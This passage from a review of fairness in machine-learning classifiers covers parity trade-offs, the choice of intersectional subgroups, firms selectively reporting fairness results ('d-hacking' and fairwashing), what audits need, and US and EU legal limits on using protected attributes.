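With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the lender accepts 62% of the first group and 50% of the second. Equal error rates produce equal acceptance rates only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore advises developers to check base rates before enforcing equal acceptance. Calibration conflicts with equal average scores for a similar reason, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows.

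According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), requiring equal acceptance rates tends to reduce accuracy, while requiring equal error rates often reduces it only slightly. Tomar's 13-point loss is an exception. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that some accuracy must be lost when the most accurate model makes unequal errors and nothing can improve it for the worst-off group. More data or a correction for biased data can make that improvement possible, and researchers have then improved accuracy and fairness together.

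The effect of a fairness requirement also depends on how many people a decision-maker can select. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measured how much precision, the share of selected people who are true positives, fell under a fair allocation. On the Adult and COMPAS data, the loss was greatest when few people could be selected, but on law school data it was greatest when many could.

A penalty is also most worthwhile when the disparity is large. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted the thresholds of ordinary models in areas from lending to healthcare. The adjustment reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the initial disparity was above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of 4 where it was below 5.

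All these estimates of lost accuracy assume that the labels are right. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adjusted reoffending models so that they classified black and white people as high-risk at similar rates. Accuracy, measured against recorded reoffending, fell, especially for black and Hispanic people. But those records depend on whom the police arrest, and if they are biased, some of the apparent loss may be a correction for that bias.

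### Who should choose the subgroups

One camp wants the subgroup class to be as rich as the data and computing power allow. Its best argument is that lists of protected groups have gaps. The court in the General Motors case recognised discrimination by race and by sex but refused to combine them, whereas a search over all conjunctions of attributes covers black women without anyone having to argue for their inclusion. Multicalibration formalises this ideal. On this view, the available evidence should limit which subgroups are included, not a developer's opinion about who deserves protection.

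The other camp replies that the subgroups still depend on opinion, because someone decided which attributes to record and how to code them. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that common datasets, including their own, treat race and gender as binary, so people of mixed heritage and non-binary people are missing from every subgroup that a search could find. A rich class of subgroups also gives each one an equal claim to correction. A hard maximum corrects only the subgroup with the largest gap at any one time, even if that subgroup is well-paid white men in their forties.

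Foulds and colleagues argue that a fairness definition should rest on an account of why groups differ. If groups have much the same potential but unfair social processes hold some people back, then unequal outcomes are unjust and should be corrected, and equal rates are usually a sensible goal. The rival view is that individual merit alone should determine outcomes, even if rates then differ. Because the same data can fit both accounts, Foulds and colleagues leave the final choice of measure to legal, political and contextual judgement.

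The deepest objection is that intersectional disadvantage is more than a difference in error rates between subgroups. A model that predicted which General Motors workers would lose their jobs in the layoff could be right about every worker, and so have no disparity in error rates. It would still predict dismissal for every black woman hired after 1970. The injustice lay in the hiring history and the seniority rule behind the layoff, and changing the model's error rates would not affect either.

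Defenders of rich subgroup classes can answer that acceptance rates would have exposed this gap, and that people have to find a gap before they can ask what caused it. They can also say that choosing subgroups politically has a poor record. Groups with influence are the most likely to get onto a list, and the court's refusal to recognise black women as a group was a human judgement about which groups count.

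Both camps are partly right, because auditing and training affect people differently. Searching a rich class of subgroups for disparities takes computing time but changes nobody's outcome, so there is little reason to restrict the search beyond what the sample can support. A penalty during training does change outcomes, usually helping one subgroup and leaving others somewhat worse off. The size of the gap alone is not enough reason to help that subgroup. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* raises the question of where to stop intersecting attributes, and for a penalty, people who can be held responsible for the answer have to decide.

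### Picking the test that the classifier passes

The same freedom lets a firm choose subgroups and measures that make its classifier look fair. It can drop a badly treated subgroup for being too small, or report error rates when acceptance rates look bad. It can also train many versions and report the one with the smallest measured gap. Suppose a firm trains 20 versions of a classifier, the true gap is 10 points in every version, and each measurement has a typical error of 3 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 4.4 points on average.

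Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, name this practice after p-hacking, in which scientists rerun an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They trained four kinds of model on ten random splits of Boston mortgage data into training and test sets, using a method meant to equalise acceptance rates for men and women. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 points against 9 to 11 for the others, but on its best split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A firm that reported only that split could present logistic regression as its fairest model.

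The gap also depends on where the model is used. In another test, Black and colleagues trained logistic regression in one part of Boston, and the gap rose from 8.7 points there to 30.6 points in a different part.

Tomar found similar instability in complete audits that compared several fairness methods and recommended one. Repeating an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, changed the recommendation 54% of the time. Narla's five failures among the large disparities also depended on procedure. Setting a minimum group size or fitting the thresholds on held-out data turned each one into a success. These changes may well be improvements, but a firm that knows the results can choose whichever procedure suits it.

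### What an outside audit needs to see

Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Tomar lists nine things an audit report should state, including every method considered, the rule for choosing between them, how much the results change when the audit is repeated, and how many people have no recorded group. The report should also give the gaps for intersections, the accuracy for the worst-off subgroup, and how often the worst-off subgroup changes between runs.

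For a worst-group disparity penalty, an auditor would also need to know the subgroup class, the size weight, λ and any temperature, since each can change which subgroup the penalty helps. Every subgroup's rates before and after the penalty would show levelling down, which a list of gaps would not. The auditor should search for subgroups independently, on data the developer has never used.

To judge whether a model is fair, an auditor needs its decisions, not just the firm's explanations of them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe "fairwashing", in which a firm builds a second model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations, while the real model discriminates.

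### What the law allows

A penalty requires protected attributes during training, but the finished classifier can work without them. This distinction matters in US lending because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids creditors from considering characteristics such as race or sex in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. It also restricts asking applicants about them, with exceptions for lenders testing their own compliance and for monitoring mortgage lending. The regulation does not specify whether a lender may use the attributes in training alone.

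Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out separate thresholds for each group more clearly than it rules out a penalty during training.

Some places require testing for bias. According to Tomar, New York City's Local Law 144 requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools to compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by their intersections. The city's rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, even if the dataset is large enough to measure them reliably.

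In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age, unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. Their providers may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they may not let other parties access it. The limit on access protects the people in the data but makes it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the provider's tests.
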